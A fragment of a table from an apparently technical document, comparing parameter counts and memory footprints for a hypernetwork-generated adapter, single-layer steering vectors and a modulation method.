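| Adapter from a plain hypernetwork | 2.6 billion | 54 GB | 6.4 GB | – |
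| Steering vectors at one layer | 8,192 | 13.5 GB | Under 0.001 GB | – |
| Modulation | 1.6 million | 13.5 GB | 0.03 GB | – |
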